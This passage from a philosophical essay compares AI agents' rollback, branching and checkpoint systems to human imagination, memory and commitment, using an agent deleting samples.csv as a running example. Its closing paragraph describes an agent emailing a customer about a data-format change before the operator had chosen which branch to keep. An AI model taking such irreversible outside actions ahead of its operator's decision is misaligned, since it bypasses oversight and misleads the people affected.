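A discarded branch resembles an action that was imagined but never taken, as long as the branch's effects stayed in its own layer. Xu and colleagues point out that in real workplaces, several agents and people often share resources, so engineers must decide what the others can see while one agent is still trying things out. The trial remains uncommitted if the others see only finished work, but if they can build on an unfinished branch, they may come to depend on something that the agent later withdraws.

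The agent may also be unaware that it is only trying something. People usually know when they are imagining, except in dreams and some illnesses. Suppose an agent deletes samples.csv, not knowing that its operator has saved a checkpoint. The operator can undo the deletion, but the agent did not regard it as provisional.

When people imagine in order to decide, the imagined result affects what they do next. In the experiments by Qian and Nguyen and their colleagues, the agents often saw an accurate result and made poor use of it. People do this too, and a person who ignores a disaster they imagined well has still imagined it. But a trial is part of a decision only if something could have used its result.

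Wang and Zheng's branches also differ from imagination because a successful trial doesn't guide a later act. The system copies the trial's changes into the original files, whereas an imagined repair would still have to be made. The branches are more like drafts, of which a writer publishes one and discards the rest. Koh and colleagues' search is closer to imagination, since the program returns to the start of a promising path and performs the actions again.

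### Who remembers the trial

If a rollback restores only the files, the agent keeps its record of what happened when it deleted samples.csv. Qian and colleagues set up their clone this way, adding the results of trials and real actions to the same history. The agent can then say what would go wrong and choose something else, as a person can after thinking an action through.

If the rollback also restores the agent's memory to its earlier state, the agent has no record of the failing tests and so has not imagined anything. It may now clear the cache, but not because it foresaw what would happen to samples.csv.

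Something outside the agent may have kept the result of the trial. Dong and colleagues describe an index in DeltaBox that mirrors the search tree, with an entry for each state the search can return to. The index survives when the system replaces the agent's process with an earlier one. A search program can likewise keep a low score for the branch without samples.csv and continue from a different state. Together, the program and the agent have tried an option, learned its result and avoided it, so the wider system has done something like imagining. A chess player with severe memory loss might analyze a move aloud, see that it loses and then forget the analysis. If her coach then tells her to play a different move, her own thinking has guided the choice, but she remembers none of it and has only the coach's advice.

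Wang and Zheng's software library lets developers choose how much information passes from one attempt to another. One pattern runs several attempts at the same time and keeps the first to succeed, so the successful agent learns nothing from the other attempts. Another runs attempts one after the other and gives each new attempt the reason the last one failed. Only the second pattern lets the successful agent benefit from the failures as a person benefits from imagining them.

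The proposed system call would go further by letting the winning process replace the process that started the branches and take over its identification number. To the program waiting for it, the two would appear to be a single continuous process. The winning process's memory would include its own work on the repair but none of its siblings' work, so nothing in it would show that other attempts had been made.

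### Who controls the search

In Koh and colleagues' system, the model proposes actions and rates pages, but a program outside the model decides which page to explore next and when to go back. *WebRollback* (2025) describes web agents that choose for themselves when to go back and to which page, but they return by reopening an earlier address, which doesn't undo an order they have placed. *Planarian* (2026) provides the same commands for saving, restoring and branching to users, agents and the software that runs agents, so which of them is in control can vary.

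Imagination can't strictly require control, because people have daydreams and unwanted images they did not choose, and nobody is aware of most of what the brain does to produce them. Control matters more for deliberate imagining, in which someone asks what would happen if they did a particular thing. An agent that saves a checkpoint because it is unsure about samples.csv is asking such a question, while an agent whose search program rolls it back after every action is not, even if both go through the same sequence of states.

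The search program could reasonably be counted as part of the agent, as the unconscious parts of a brain are part of a person. This larger agent controls and remembers its trials, even if the language model does neither. But it also got samples.csv back, so it never lost the file permanently.

An agent with control doesn't necessarily use it well. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, some models were free to use the clone or ignore it. Of these, GPT-5 tried something in the clone in about 21% of tasks, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in more than 99%. GPT-5's average success rate rose by one percentage point, while Llama-4-Maverick's fell by eight.

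### Commitment when somebody keeps a branch

Inside the sandbox, rollback removes the commitment from a single trial. The agent can delete samples.csv, and rollback can restore it. But a search that is supposed to produce something has to stop eventually. When the operator keeps the branch that cleared the cache, the other branches are no longer available, and that branch becomes the history of the user's repository. In this sense, rollback moves the commitment from acting to keeping a result. Similarly, Aaronson thought that the real decision about AI poems belonged to whoever picked one out of a thousand.

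The agent doesn't necessarily make this commitment. If the system keeps the first branch that passes the tests, the outcome may depend on which test run finished first, and nobody has compared the alternatives. The system has committed the change in the database engineer's sense, but it is hard to identify anyone who chose it over the others. If the agent remembers all three trials and decides to keep one, it is much more like a person making up their mind. Sartre would recognize the structure of choosing one possibility and giving up others, though he would still ask whether the agent had any ends of its own.

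Someone influenced by Kierkegaard could object that the choice is now too safe, because the agent already knows how each option turned out. This is partly true, since the agent knows which branch passed the tests, but it doesn't know how the repair will work over the next year. A couple who live together before marrying also know more than a couple who don't, and they can still commit themselves.

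Keeping a branch isn't always final, either. In Wang and Zheng's design, a branch within a branch commits only to its parent, which may later abort and discard everything. An operator with an older checkpoint can also go back after a commit. The changes then become final only when everyone who could restore the earlier state has decided not to, or when others rely on the result in ways that nobody can roll back. In a test, the operator may discard every branch after recording the scores, in which case rollback removes the commitment to any changes in the sandbox rather than postponing it.

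The agent emailed the customer about the new data format before the operator had chosen which branch to keep. The operator then kept a different branch, and the company had to explain to the customer that the format wasn't going to change.
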